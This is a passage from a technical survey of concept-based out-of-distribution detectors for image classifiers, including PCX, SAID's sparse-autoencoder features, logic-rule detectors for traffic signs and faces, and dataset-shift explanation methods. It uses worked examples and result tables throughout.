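Choi and colleagues explain detectors that compute their scores without concepts, so they need a rebuilt copy of the detector to check how much the concepts account for. Several newer detectors don't need the copy because they compute the score from concepts directly. They record which concepts the classifier typically uses for each class, and they flag an input whose concepts differ too much from those of its predicted class. Nobody has to label the concepts beforehand, but a person or another model still has to work out what each one means.

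### Concept relevance scores and prototypes

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) in *Understanding the Extra Ordinary*. PCX treats each channel of a network layer as one concept and measures how much that concept contributes to the logit of the predicted class. In a layer with 512 channels, each picture gets 512 concept relevance scores. Unlike the concept scores of Choi and colleagues, which measure how strongly a concept is present, relevance scores measure how much the classifier relies on it.

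PCX usually computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an existing method that starts with the logit's value and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives 3 units of input from one neuron and 1 unit from another, the first gets 1.5 and the second gets 0.5. PCX then sums each channel's relevance over all positions in the image and converts the sums to shares by dividing them by the total absolute relevance.

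Dreyer and colleagues found that relevance scores detected outliers better than activations. They modelled eight classes from one animal family, such as terriers, and tested whether the model could recognise pictures of five other classes from the same family as outliers. The AUROC was between 70.9 and 82.8 with LRP relevance scores, depending on the network, compared with between 54.3 and 57.7 with the highest activation of each channel.

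To describe what is normal for class k, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance scores of that class's training pictures. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

pₖ(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here ν is the list of relevance scores, and the weights λᵢ add up to one. Each distribution has a centre μᵢ, which PCX calls a prototype, and a covariance matrix Σᵢ. The detector's score is log pₖ(ν) for the predicted class k, so a picture with an unusual combination of relevance scores gets a low score.

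Several prototypes per class can represent different kinds of ordinary picture, such as leaping and underwater dolphins, whereas an ID profile has only one average. In an example from Dreyer and colleagues, a single prototype for "fireboat" shows boats spraying a little water, while several prototypes separate boats with fountains of different strengths from boats with none.

### What a user sees

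PCX shows the flagged picture next to the training picture closest to its nearest prototype. For selected concepts, it also shows example crops, a heat map that locates the concept in the picture, and the difference between the concept's relevance in the picture and in the prototype. In one example, the classifier labels a picture "flamingo" and PCX rates it as slightly unusual. The relevance of feathers is 0.3 percentage points higher than in the prototype, that of water is 2 points higher, and that of red colour is 3 points lower. The user learns that the picture has more water and a paler bird than usual.

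The classifier can also label outliers correctly. Dreyer and colleagues show a picture of an ostrich behind a fence, where the fence has a high relevance and the usual concepts for the shape of the head are missing. They also show a very low-resolution picture of an ambulance, where blur has a high relevance and the usual concept of a vehicle's side with dark windows is missing. A user told only that the ostrich picture is an outlier would have no reason to keep the answer "ostrich", but one who sees that the fence made the picture unusual can check the bird and accept the answer.

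Relevance scores are shares of a total, so a concept's score can differ from its usual value even when its own contribution hasn't changed. Suppose feathers, red colour and water usually contribute 4, 4 and 2 units, or 40%, 40% and 20%. If water contributes 10 units in one picture and the others are unchanged, the shares become 22%, 22% and 56%. Feathers and red colour now look underused, although they contribute as much to the logit as before.

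As in the bar charts of Choi and colleagues, the largest difference need not be the main reason for a low score. With a single Gaussian, the log-likelihood depends on the quantity

δ = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)

which gives more weight to differences in concepts that rarely vary. The following invented example has two concepts that vary independently.

| Concept | Difference from prototype | Standard deviation | Contribution to δ |
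|---|---|---|---|
| Water | +4 points | 4 points | 1 |
| Red colour | −3 points | 1 point | 9 |

Water has the larger difference, but red colour accounts for nine tenths of δ. Dreyer and colleagues give this breakdown in their appendix, including terms for unusual combinations of two concepts. Their figures show only the raw differences, whereas plotting the contributions would show how much of the score comes from each concept or combination.

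### How well PCX detects

Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with three older detectors on classifiers for CUB-200 (birds), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and the first 50 classes of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The table gives the AUROC averaged over three networks and four OOD datasets.

| ID dataset | PCX | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 80.8 |
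| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 99.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 84.3 |

Most of PCX's lead over Energy on birds comes from EfficientNet, where PCX averages 97.1 and Energy 70.8. On the other two networks, PCX leads by less than 3 points. The OOD pictures for the bird classifiers were scenes, textures and ImageNet pictures without birds. The results for animals from the same family suggest that an unfamiliar species of bird would probably be much harder to detect.

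These experiments used one prototype per class, so they don't show whether several prototypes improve OOD detection. With a single Gaussian per class, PCX is close to the Mahalanobis detector, except that it uses relevance instead of activations, gives each class its own covariance matrix and considers only the predicted class. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement.

The covariance matrices probably don't explain the result on birds. CUB-200 has about 30 training pictures per class, far too few to estimate how hundreds of channels vary together, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data. A simpler version of PCX that measures plain distance to the prototype reaches 97.1 on birds. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, the simpler version reaches only 80.9, so the covariance matrices help more there.

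PCX can also explain why it missed an OOD input. One of the networks labelled a blurry picture from a collection of scenes as "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted it because blur was highly relevant to both the picture and a prototype of the class. Many training pictures of ties are low-resolution, so the classifier had learned to associate blur with ties. The explanation is useful to a developer, but the example shows a weakness of any detector that treats the classifier's usual behaviour as normal. An OOD picture can look ordinary if it contains a shortcut that the classifier relies on for a class.

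### Prototypes in other settings

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies PCX to models that outline flooded areas or draw boxes around cars. It computes the relevance scores separately for each outline or box, so one car in a picture can count as unusual even if the rest are ordinary. The paper deletes and inserts concepts to test whether they affect the model's output.

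For pictures of the digestive tract, *NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) also computes relevance at the layer before the classifier's output. Its score combines the distance to the nearest class centre with the size of the activations and the relevance of the layer's bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the picture. The user sees relevance maps for the four most relevant channels. Chhetri and colleagues found the bias relevance especially good at separating ID from OOD pictures, but the bias has no location in the picture and no obvious meaning, so the maps can leave out an important part of the score. One reviewer noted that the method performed very well with a transformer but much less well with a convolutional network.

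Prototypes can also be whole pictures. In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) train a network to compress and rebuild pictures, and learn class prototypes in the compressed space. The network can turn each prototype back into a picture, which shows users what the detector treats as normal. Users still have to work out which property of a flagged picture differs from the prototype, while the concepts listed by PCX partly identify that difference.

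### A rank test on nearest neighbours

*STOOD-X methodology* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) presents a detector, STOOD-X, that compares distances between pictures in the network's feature space. It finds the 500 training pictures of the predicted class that are closest to the new picture, then finds the nearest neighbours of each of those pictures. If the new picture is in-distribution, it should be about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs. The method does not assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution.

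STOOD-X compares the two groups of distances with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which uses only their order. Suppose the three distances from the new picture are all larger than the nine among its neighbours. If every order were equally likely, this would happen once in 220 cases, so the p-value is about 0.005. STOOD-X uses the p-value as its score and flags the picture if the score is below a chosen level.

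The p-value is the probability of such large distances if the picture is ID. Sevillano-García and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that the picture is ID, but it doesn't account for how common OOD pictures are, so a p-value of 2% doesn't mean a 2% chance that the picture is ID. The test also assumes that the distances are independent. All 500 start from the same picture, so one slightly unusual feature can make them all larger and produce a very small p-value for an ID picture. The score can still rank pictures by how unfamiliar they are.

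Sevillano-García and colleagues tested STOOD-X on a benchmark that divides OOD data into near and far by how closely the images resemble the ID classes. On an ImageNet vision transformer, STOOD-X had the highest AUROC of twelve detectors on near data (81.9, against 80.1 for the next best) and came slightly below the best on far data (92.2 against 92.8). On ResNet-50, it scored lower than a variant of Mahalanobis on both near data (77.7 against 80.6) and far data (85.3 against 87.5). The researchers chose what share of features to use based on performance on the near data, which gives STOOD-X a small advantage.

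Only the second stage, which explains the decision, uses concepts. The user sees the flagged picture beside its two nearest neighbours, with heat maps for the most important channels. In one example, the classifier labels an OOD picture "fox" with a score of 2%. The channels that respond to a fox's face and a fox's back both highlight a stone in the middle of the picture. Another channel responds to stones in the background, which also appear in the neighbouring pictures of foxes. A user can see that there is no fox and that the classifier has learned to associate stones with foxes.

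This explains the label "fox" well, but it is less closely connected to the score than the explanation in PCX. The score comes from distances to 500 pictures across many features. The user sees only two of those pictures and three of the features, so the display could omit a feature that made the input picture unusual. The heat maps show where the three features matter to the classifier, not how much each one increased the distances.

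### Sparse autoencoders

PCX assumes that each channel stands for one concept, but a channel can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a new set of features from the activations. It consists of an encoder, which turns the activations a into a code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the code:

z = TopK(Wa + b), â = Dz

The TopK function keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the average squared distance between a and â. Each entry of the code is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in activation space. An SAE therefore finds concept vectors without labelled examples.

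Suppose a layer has two activations and the SAE has learned three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations (3, 4) from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If only one feature may be active, the SAE can rebuild activations more accurately by learning a direction for each common pattern, such as stripes. Researchers hope that each feature will therefore correspond to one recognisable property, but the training only rewards accurate rebuilding.

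SAEs became popular for studying language models, where researchers found many interpretable features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach to vision transformers by training SAEs on the activations of individual image patches.

### Scoring a picture by its sparse features

Karmacharya and colleagues built a detector called SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection) from such features. They trained one SAE for each of four layers of an ImageNet classifier, using only ID images, and left the classifier unchanged. For each layer, they stored the mean SAE code of each class's training images.

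For a new picture, SAID takes the class ĉ that the classifier predicts and compares the picture's code at each layer l with the mean code μ of that class. It uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they have no active feature in common. The final score is the average over the layers:

s_l = (z_l · μ_{ĉ,l}) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_{ĉ,l}‖), S(x) = average of s_l over the layers

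SAID flags the picture if S(x) is below a threshold. For example, suppose a layer has three features and the mean code of the predicted class is (2, 2, 0). A picture with the code (3, 0, 1) lacks the second feature, which the class usually has, and contains the third, which the class usually lacks. The similarity is 6 / (√10 · √8) = 0.67.

| Code | Compared with the class | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
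| (3, 3, 0) | same pattern | 1.00 |
| (3, 3, 1) | unexpected feature present | 0.97 |
| (3, 0, 0) | expected feature missing | 0.71 |
| (3, 0, 1) | both | 0.67 |

The missing feature lowers the similarity more here because it is strong in the class mean, while the unexpected feature is weak. At a strength of 3, the unexpected feature alone would lower the similarity to 0.82. Averaging over layers reduces the effect of a mismatch that appears in only one layer. If the other three layers had similarities of 0.90, the picture's final score would be 0.84.

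Cosine similarity depends on the relative strengths of the features, not their overall strength, so (6, 0, 2) gets the same 0.67 as (3, 0, 1). Karmacharya and colleagues found it worked better overall than the other distance measures they tried.

SAID has only one mean per class, so it has the same problem with the two kinds of dolphin picture. Suppose half of a class's pictures have the code (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and every picture, though ordinary, has a similarity of 0.71 to the mean. Since SAID applies the same threshold to all classes, it may wrongly flag more pictures from varied classes than from uniform ones. Several means per class, like the prototypes in PCX, could reduce this effect.

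The codes are also less sparse than the name suggests. On the vision transformer, each SAE has 2,048 features. Up to 128 are active in each of the two earlier layers and up to 384 in each of the two later ones, so up to 1,024 features can influence one picture's score. Karmacharya and colleagues found that allowing more active features improves detection up to a point, but also makes a complete explanation longer.

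### Where SAID's gains come from

Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven other detectors on eight OOD datasets with new kinds of content. On the vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4 and an FPR95 of 26.4%. Mahalanobis had the next highest AUROC, 89.4, with an FPR95 of 35.2%, and the lowest FPR95 among the other seven was 33.9%. On ResNet-50, SAID (AUROC 89.6, FPR95 30.5%) performed about as well as ViM (89.3, 29.3%), a detector that combines the logits with the activations.

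The averages hide large differences between datasets. The following table gives the AUROC on the vision transformer.

| OOD dataset | SAID | Mahalanobis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 72.6 | 71.3 | 1.3 |
| NINCO (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 87.3 | 86.4 | 0.9 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 96.4 | 96.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 92.9 | 92.3 | 0.6 |
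| Textures | 95.3 | 89.3 | 6.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.6 | 93.8 | 4.8 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 98.2 | 93.4 | 4.8 |
| COVID (chest X-rays) | 98.1 | 92.6 | 5.5 |

Textures, digits, clothing and X-rays account for 87% of SAID's total gain. On SSB-Hard and NINCO, the two hardest sets, a variant of Mahalanobis scores within 0.1 points of SAID, and SAID's FPR95 on SSB-Hard is still 84%. The gain is concentrated where an explanation is least necessary, since a person can recognise a chest X-ray among ordinary photographs at a glance.

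On ResNet-50, SAID does worse than Energy on SSB-Hard, with an AUROC of 64.3 against 72.1. Its small lead in the average depends on the digit, clothing and X-ray datasets. Without them, SAID averages 84.0 and a detector that uses the largest logit averages 84.3.

Part of the improvement may come from using several layers rather than from the sparse features. Adding the intermediate layers raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset, but a nearest-neighbour detector gained even more from them, with or without SAEs. SAID needs less storage because it keeps one mean code per class and layer, while the nearest-neighbour detector stores and searches a large set of training examples.

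The layer where similarity is low also gives the user some information about why an input was flagged. Karmacharya and colleagues report that the earlier layers separate corrupted pictures from normal ones best, and that pictures with different kinds of corruption form visible clusters there. Low similarity only in the early layers could suggest blur or noise. But the layer alone doesn't show whether a flag is due to semantic or covariate shift, because early layers also work best for textures, which are new content (semantic shift), and the last layer works best for drawings and other renditions of familiar objects (covariate shift).

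### Content for which there is no feature

SAID uses only the SAE's encoder after training, so its score doesn't reflect how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. An SAE trained on ID images may have no feature for something new. An unfamiliar image can then have the same code as a familiar one, and therefore the same score, with the difference appearing only in the reconstruction error.

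For language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, include this error in their score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here x is the model's activations for one token (a piece of text), s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. Higher values mean less familiar text. The second term increases when rare features are active. A feature active on 1% of training examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of 0.

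In a small model trained on children's stories without typos, adding a typo to every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. Suresh and colleagues designed the score to work whether or not anyone can interpret the features, so it measures how unfamiliar a text is without explaining why. An analyst could list the rare features that contribute most to the score, but the reconstruction error can't be broken down into features this way. A large error would show that the text contains something the sparse autoencoder has no concept for, but not what it is.

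### Naming the features and testing the names

Karmacharya and colleagues label each of SAID's features by collecting the ID training pictures that activate it most strongly and asking the vision-language model GPT-5.5 to describe in one sentence what they have in common. The labels are phrases like "white and brown dogs" or "spiders on a spider web". For a new picture, the user can read the labels of the most active features at each layer.

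Such a list omits features that are missing from the input. For the code (3, 0, 1), it would contain the first and third features, although the absence of the second accounts for most of the drop in the score. The class mean gives each feature's usual strength, so an analyst could restore each missing feature to that strength, remove each unexpected one and report the changes that raise the similarity most.

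Karmacharya and colleagues tested the labels on 200 ID pictures from 40 classes, 200 pictures with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. They gave GPT-5.5 each picture with the labels of its most active features and asked whether each label could apply. The labels fitted ID pictures more often than either kind of OOD picture, and the gap was larger in later layers. The researchers warn that a mismatch in a later layer may come from a difference that arose earlier in the network.

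The main weakness of the test is that the same model wrote the labels and judged them. If GPT-5.5 misses a background pattern when writing a label, it may miss it again when judging the label. Suppose a feature responds to grass, and most of the pictures that strongly activate it show dogs on grass. GPT-5.5 might label the feature "dogs" and then confirm the label on every new picture of a dog on grass. The instructions were also lenient, since they told the model to reject a label only if it clearly did not fit. Human judges, or a model from another developer, would provide a more independent check. Including randomly chosen labels would show how often the judge accepts a label unrelated to the picture.

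The low agreement on OOD pictures also has two possible explanations. The network may mistake part of an X-ray for a spider web, in which case the label correctly describes the mistake. Or the feature may respond to thin lines in general, and the label is too narrow because the training pictures with the most striking thin lines showed spider webs. Dreyer and colleagues found something similar in PCX, where a concept that seemed to stand for spider webs probably also responded to the writing on cartons. Labels based on ID pictures are most likely to mislead when a feature responds to something those pictures don't contain, and this is most likely to happen with flagged inputs.

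## Detectors that test concepts named in advance

SAID starts with features that GPT-5.5 then names, but other detectors use concepts that people choose in advance, such as "red" and "octagonal". Networks learn to recognise these concepts, and the detector flags an input when the recognised concepts don't fit together or don't fit the predicted class. The explanation is in words, for example that the picture shows a red square although priority-road signs are yellow.

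### Rules about traffic signs

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, built such a detector for German traffic signs. Their dataset has 43 classes of sign, and traffic law fixes the colour and shape of each. They trained separate networks to recognise the class, the colour and the shape. Nobody had to label colours or shapes by hand, because the class determines both. Each class has a rule, such as

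class = stop sign → colour = red and shape = octagon

The right side must hold whenever the left side does, so a picture with any other predicted class satisfies this rule automatically. The networks can produce 1,720 combinations of class, colour and shape. Only 43 satisfy all the rules, and the detector flags the rest. For a valid combination, it uses a weighted sum of the networks' MSP scores, so it can still flag a picture that breaks no rule.

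In one example, the classifier labels an OOD picture "priority road" with 100% confidence, so MSP would accept it. The other networks recognise a red square, but the rule requires yellow, so the detector flags the picture. In another, the classifier mistakes a partly hidden sign for "keep right" with 96% confidence. The detector flags it because the other networks correctly recognise a yellow square and the rule requires a blue circle. Like the flag on the horse mistaken for a collie, this second flag counts as a detection error although it stopped a wrong answer.

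Without the MSP scores, the rules give an input one of only two scores. The AUROC of such a detector is

AUROC = (1 + share of OOD flagged − share of ID flagged) / 2

The rules alone reached an AUROC of 86.1%, so they flagged OOD pictures 72 percentage points more often than traffic signs. But the networks' average MSP score had an AUROC of 99.77% without the rules, and adding them raised it only to 99.85%. The OOD pictures were textures, scenes and everyday objects, which are easy to tell from traffic signs.

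On pictures of primates, the rules lowered the AUROC from 95.9 to 92.2, while ViM reached 99.6. Kirchheim and colleagues took these rules from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They include the rules that every gibbon is a lesser ape and that no ape is a monkey. The classifier had mislabelled 47% of the ID pictures that the rules rejected, compared with 19% of all ID pictures. In the other 53% the class was right, so one of the seven networks for the higher levels of the hierarchy must have been wrong. If eight networks were each right 97% of the time, independently of one another, all eight would be right on only 78% of pictures.

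Kirchheim and colleagues point out that a new rule can only reduce the number of valid combinations, so adding one never makes the detector accept a combination it flagged before. They conclude that a growing system becomes "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe". This assumes that needless rejections are harmless, but they may not be if a car brakes whenever it rejects a sign.

### From a broken rule to a score

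Strict rules treat every violation alike, even if a rule has many exceptions. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier give each rule a weight. A Markov logic network assigns a probability to every combination z of concept values:

P(z) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(z)) / Z

Here φᵢ(z) is 1 if z satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training chooses the weights that make the combinations in the ID data as probable as possible, so a rule that almost always holds tends to get a large weight. The rule that stop signs are octagonal has a weight of about 4.89, so a combination that breaks only this rule is exp(4.89) ≈ 133 times less probable than one that satisfies all the rules.

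Z is the same for every input, so the detector leaves it out and computes an outlier score, which is higher for less familiar inputs:

D(z) = −Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(z)

Suppose there are only two other rules, with weights of 3 and 2. A picture labelled "stop sign" that satisfies all three rules has an outlier score of −9.89. If the shape network recognises a square instead of an octagon, the score rises by 4.89 to −5.00.

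The full method multiplies D by p, the estimated share of ID inputs that an existing detector, such as Energy, would score as at least as unusual as the input being tested. For a very unusual input, p is close to 0.

| Shape of the "stop sign" | p | Score from the rules | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| octagon | 0.60 | −9.89 | −5.93 |
| square | 0.60 | −5.00 | −3.00 |
| octagon | 0.01 | −9.89 | −0.10 |
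| square | 0.01 | −5.00 | −0.05 |

The broken rule adds 2.93 to the combined score when p is 0.60, but only 0.05 when p is 0.01. In the last row, nearly all of the high score comes from the existing detector, whose output remains unexplained. A user who sees only the broken rule would attribute the high score to the shape, so an accurate explanation has to include p.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier added the rules to eight existing detectors and tested the combinations on traffic signs and on CelebA, a set of face photographs with yes/no attributes such as "grey hair". The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors.

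| Existing detector | Signs, alone | Signs, with rules | Faces, alone | Faces, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.0 | 99.6 | 48.7 | 60.7 |
| Energy | 99.1 | 99.5 | 45.2 | 73.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.2 | 99.7 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Average MSP of the concept networks | 99.8 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 90.4 |

All eight detectors improved on both datasets. On faces, however, the rules alone had an AUROC of 84.1, higher than the combined result for five of the eight, including MSP and Energy. When the existing detector is no better than chance, multiplying by p mostly adds noise to the rules.

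On traffic signs, strict and weighted rules both have an AUROC of 86.2, because the law allows hardly any exceptions. On faces, strict rules score 51.1 and weighted rules score 84.1.

The method needs a separate network for each concept. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also tried a version for traffic signs that needs less computation, in which the class, colour and shape predictions share everything except their last layer. The AUROC of the rules fell from 86.2 to 53.6. If a shared network mistakes a picture for a stop sign, it will probably also predict "red" and "octagon" from the same features, so the mistake breaks no rule.

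### Searching for rules

No law determines which attributes go together in a face, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier searched for rules automatically. They combined 14 attributes into 702 candidate rules and considered the candidates one at a time. For each, they trained the detector with the candidate added and kept it if the AUROC on validation data rose by at least one percentage point. The validation data included OOD pictures of textures. The search kept five rules:

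- The person is young.
- Heavy make-up implies grey hair.
- Lipstick implies grey hair.
- Lipstick implies no beard.
- Not being male implies no beard.

The two rules about grey hair probably have negative weights, because most people who wear lipstick don't have grey hair. Breaking a rule with a negative weight makes a face more familiar, so a user who reads the rule without its weight would draw the opposite conclusion.

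The search also rewards rules that work for reasons a user wouldn't guess. A network trained to recognise young people will also classify a brick wall. If it tends to classify textures as "not young", the first rule separates faces from textures well. The explanation for a flagged wall would then be that it isn't young, when the relevant fact is that the image contains no face. If the rule's weight is positive, it also raises the outlier score of an ordinary photograph of an older person.

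Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that learned rules, such as the one about beards, can discriminate against minorities. They add that people can see an explicit rule and change its weight, which is much harder to do with a bias hidden in a network's parameters.

To test how much the rules depend on the OOD data, Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the search with each of their OOD datasets in turn and tested the rules, combined with Mahalanobis, on the others. The rules usually improved on Mahalanobis alone, but rules found using random noise made it worse. When they accepted any gain in AUROC, however small, the search kept 40 rules and overfitted the validation data.

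### Disagreement between a class and its attributes

An earlier method, from *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020), accepts or rejects each prediction without scoring the violations. A network predicts a traffic sign's class and also its colours, shape, numbers and symbols. The system works out which classes these attributes support and accepts the prediction only if they support the predicted class and no other.

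| Predicted class | Recognised attributes | Classes supported | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 | round, red and white, 8, 0 | speed limit 80 | accept |
| Speed limit 80 | round, red and white, 0 | none | reject |
| Bicycle lane | triangular, red and white, bicycle, uneven | bumpy road, bicycle lane | reject |

Unlike the relative similarity of Artelt and colleagues, this check can help distinguish novel inputs, which may support no class, from ambiguous ones, which support several. The distinction isn't reliable, because the second sign in the table may be a normal one on which the network failed to detect the 8.

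Kronenberger and Haselhoff compared several designs. When the network predicted the class and the attributes independently from shared features, accuracy was 92.3% on all signs and 98.1% on the signs it accepted, with 15.1% rejected. When it used the attributes to help predict the class, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.4%, with 11.7% rejected. These figures imply that about 60% of the rejected predictions were correct in the first design and about 88% in the second. All the test images were traffic signs, so the results don't show how well the check would detect OOD inputs.

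Naming a concept in advance doesn't guarantee that a network learns it. Among the German signs, only "priority road" is both square and mainly yellow, so a network could learn to identify "yellow" on that sign from its shape. Kronenberger and Haselhoff therefore added artificial signs, including square ones in other colours. The artificial signs made up about 39% of their data.

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for systems that draw boxes around people and cars in street scenes. The monitor cuts out each box and passes it to a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from them alone. The concepts are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for a person, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for a car. If the bottleneck model doesn't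 confirm the class of the box, the monitor raises an alarm, and the missing parts can serve as the explanation.

Without further training, the monitor caught few errors. On MS COCO, it caught 4% of the boxes labelled "person" that overlapped no real person, and 12% of the equivalent errors for cars. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 of the missed cases and found missing or inaccurate dataset labels in most of them, so the true rates may be higher.

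On another driving dataset, the monitor at first caught 1% of the false boxes for pedestrians, which here include badly placed ones. After Keser and colleagues trained it further on boxes they had marked as correct or false, it caught 95%, and 72% of its alarms were justified. The 95% is weaker evidence about named concepts, because the monitor had learned from the object detector's own errors. The extra training may also have changed what outputs such as "leg" respond to, which would make the explanation less reliable even though the alarms improved.

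### Explaining a change in a whole dataset

*Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) presents Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD), which uses named concepts to test whether a set of new images comes from the same distribution as the training data and ranks the concepts that have changed. A network predicts the concepts for every image in both sets. A statistical test then compares the two sets' predictions for each concept, and CBSD reports a shift if at least one concept differs at the 5% significance level.

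One version of CBSD uses the most likely value of each concept and a chi-squared test. Suppose squares, ellipses and hearts are equally common in the training data, but a new set of 90 images contains 10 squares, 40 ellipses and 40 hearts. If the training proportions are known exactly, the expected number of each is 30, and the test statistic is

χ² = (10 − 30)²/30 + (40 − 30)²/30 + (40 − 30)²/30 = 20

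If there were no real change, a value this large would occur about once in 22,000 sets. The other version of CBSD keeps the predicted probabilities and uses tests for continuous values, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

To rank the concepts, Wijaya and colleagues divide each test statistic by the sum of all of them:

concept shift score of concept i = tᵢ / Σₗ tₗ

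If shape and size are the only concepts and their statistics are 20 and 5, their scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The ranking can mislead when concepts have different numbers of values. The chi-squared statistic for an unchanged concept averages one less than its number of values, which is 2 for three shapes but 39 for 40 angles of rotation. In the example with 90 images, rotation could therefore rank above shape without having changed. The p-values take the number of values into account, so an analyst should use them to discard unchanged concepts before ranking the rest.

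Wijaya and colleagues tested CBSD on two artificial datasets, where they could control every property. dSprites contains images of white squares, ellipses and hearts of different sizes, angles and positions, and 3dshapes contains images of coloured solid objects in a room. The tests used 10 to 10,000 new images, and the researchers removed or altered some images to create a shift.

They compared CBSD with a method that applies the same tests to an ordinary classifier's output. Both worked well when the shift changed how common the classes were. When the shift affected only the size or position of the dSprites shapes, the version that used the classifier's predicted class never detected it, even with 10,000 images. The version that used the class probabilities sometimes did, but only with large sets. The classifier had learned to recognise shapes, so its output hardly depended on size or position.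 CBSD detected these shifts because its network also had to predict those properties.

The rankings also matched the changes. Shape ranked first when the researchers removed images of one class from dSprites, size when they changed the mix of sizes, and position when they moved the shapes. In 3dshapes, the classes are the 32 combinations of eight sizes and four shapes, and Wijaya and colleagues were surprised to find size much more affected than shape. If the shift came from removing a class, that would explain the difference, because losing one combination removes a quarter of the images of that size but only an eighth of the images of that shape.

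Explaining an alarm about a set of images is easier than explaining a flag on one input, partly because an analyst can compare how often a concept appears in the set and in the training data. Suppose 20% of the training images show small objects. One new image of a small object is unremarkable, but if 60 of 100 new images show small objects, the count is 10 standard deviations above the expected 20. Saying that small objects have become more common then fully describes the change, and an analyst can check it by counting.

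Errors in the concept predictions also matter less when comparing sets of images than when explaining a single image. CBSD's network chose the right angle for only 52% of the dSprites images, so an explanation that mentions an image's angle would be wrong almost half the time. Comparing two sets can still show that the angles have changed if the network makes the same kinds of error on both.

The disadvantage is that a statement about a set doesn't identify the unusual images in it, and a single chest X-ray among 10,000 photographs would barely change any frequency. In *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025) explain both the set and its individual images, though with concepts found without labels. They train a classifier to distinguish images from before and after a change, find the concept that contributes most to its output for each image, and count how often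 each concept ranks first in each period. An analyst can read the counts as a summary or look up the concept for one image. In a stream of wolf and fox pictures, the most frequent concepts that appeared only before the change showed red wolves and arctic foxes, which the researchers had removed from the later pictures. Roberts and colleagues suggest applying the approach to rejection and outlier detection in future work.

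### Concepts proposed for each image

A vision-language model can propose the names itself. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) give such a model an image and ask it to name 20 classes that look similar to the image and 20 that look dissimilar. They then show the model the image again and ask for its confidence in each ID class, each proposed class and "none of these classes". The detector's score is the highest confidence among the ID classes after a softmax.

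In one example, the model first labelled a picture of a doughnut "bagel", an ID class. When it could also choose from names it had proposed itself, it chose "chocolate dipped donut". Because softmax scores sum to one, a high score for the doughnut lowers the score for the bagel, which makes the detector more likely to flag the picture.

Kim, Lee and Hwang tested the method on ImageNet-200 with three models that were current in 2024.

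| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 63.1 | 93.2 | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| InternVL2-76B | 75.3 | 90.6 | 44.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 94.6 | 19.3% | 25.7% |

FPR95 worsened for the two stronger models. Kim, Lee and Hwang attribute this to a few ID images with doubtful labels, for which the models gave better names than the official ones. When the detector had to accept only 90% of ID images, the share of OOD images it wrongly accepted with GPT-4o fell from 15.6% to 4.0%. The figures also exclude invalid answers, and GPT-4o's share of valid answers fell from 88% to 80%, so its two AUROC values come from partly different images.

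The proposed names have to fit the particular image. When GPT-4o proposed names based only on the list of ID classes, the AUROC of InternVL2-26B rose just from 63.1 to 65.9.

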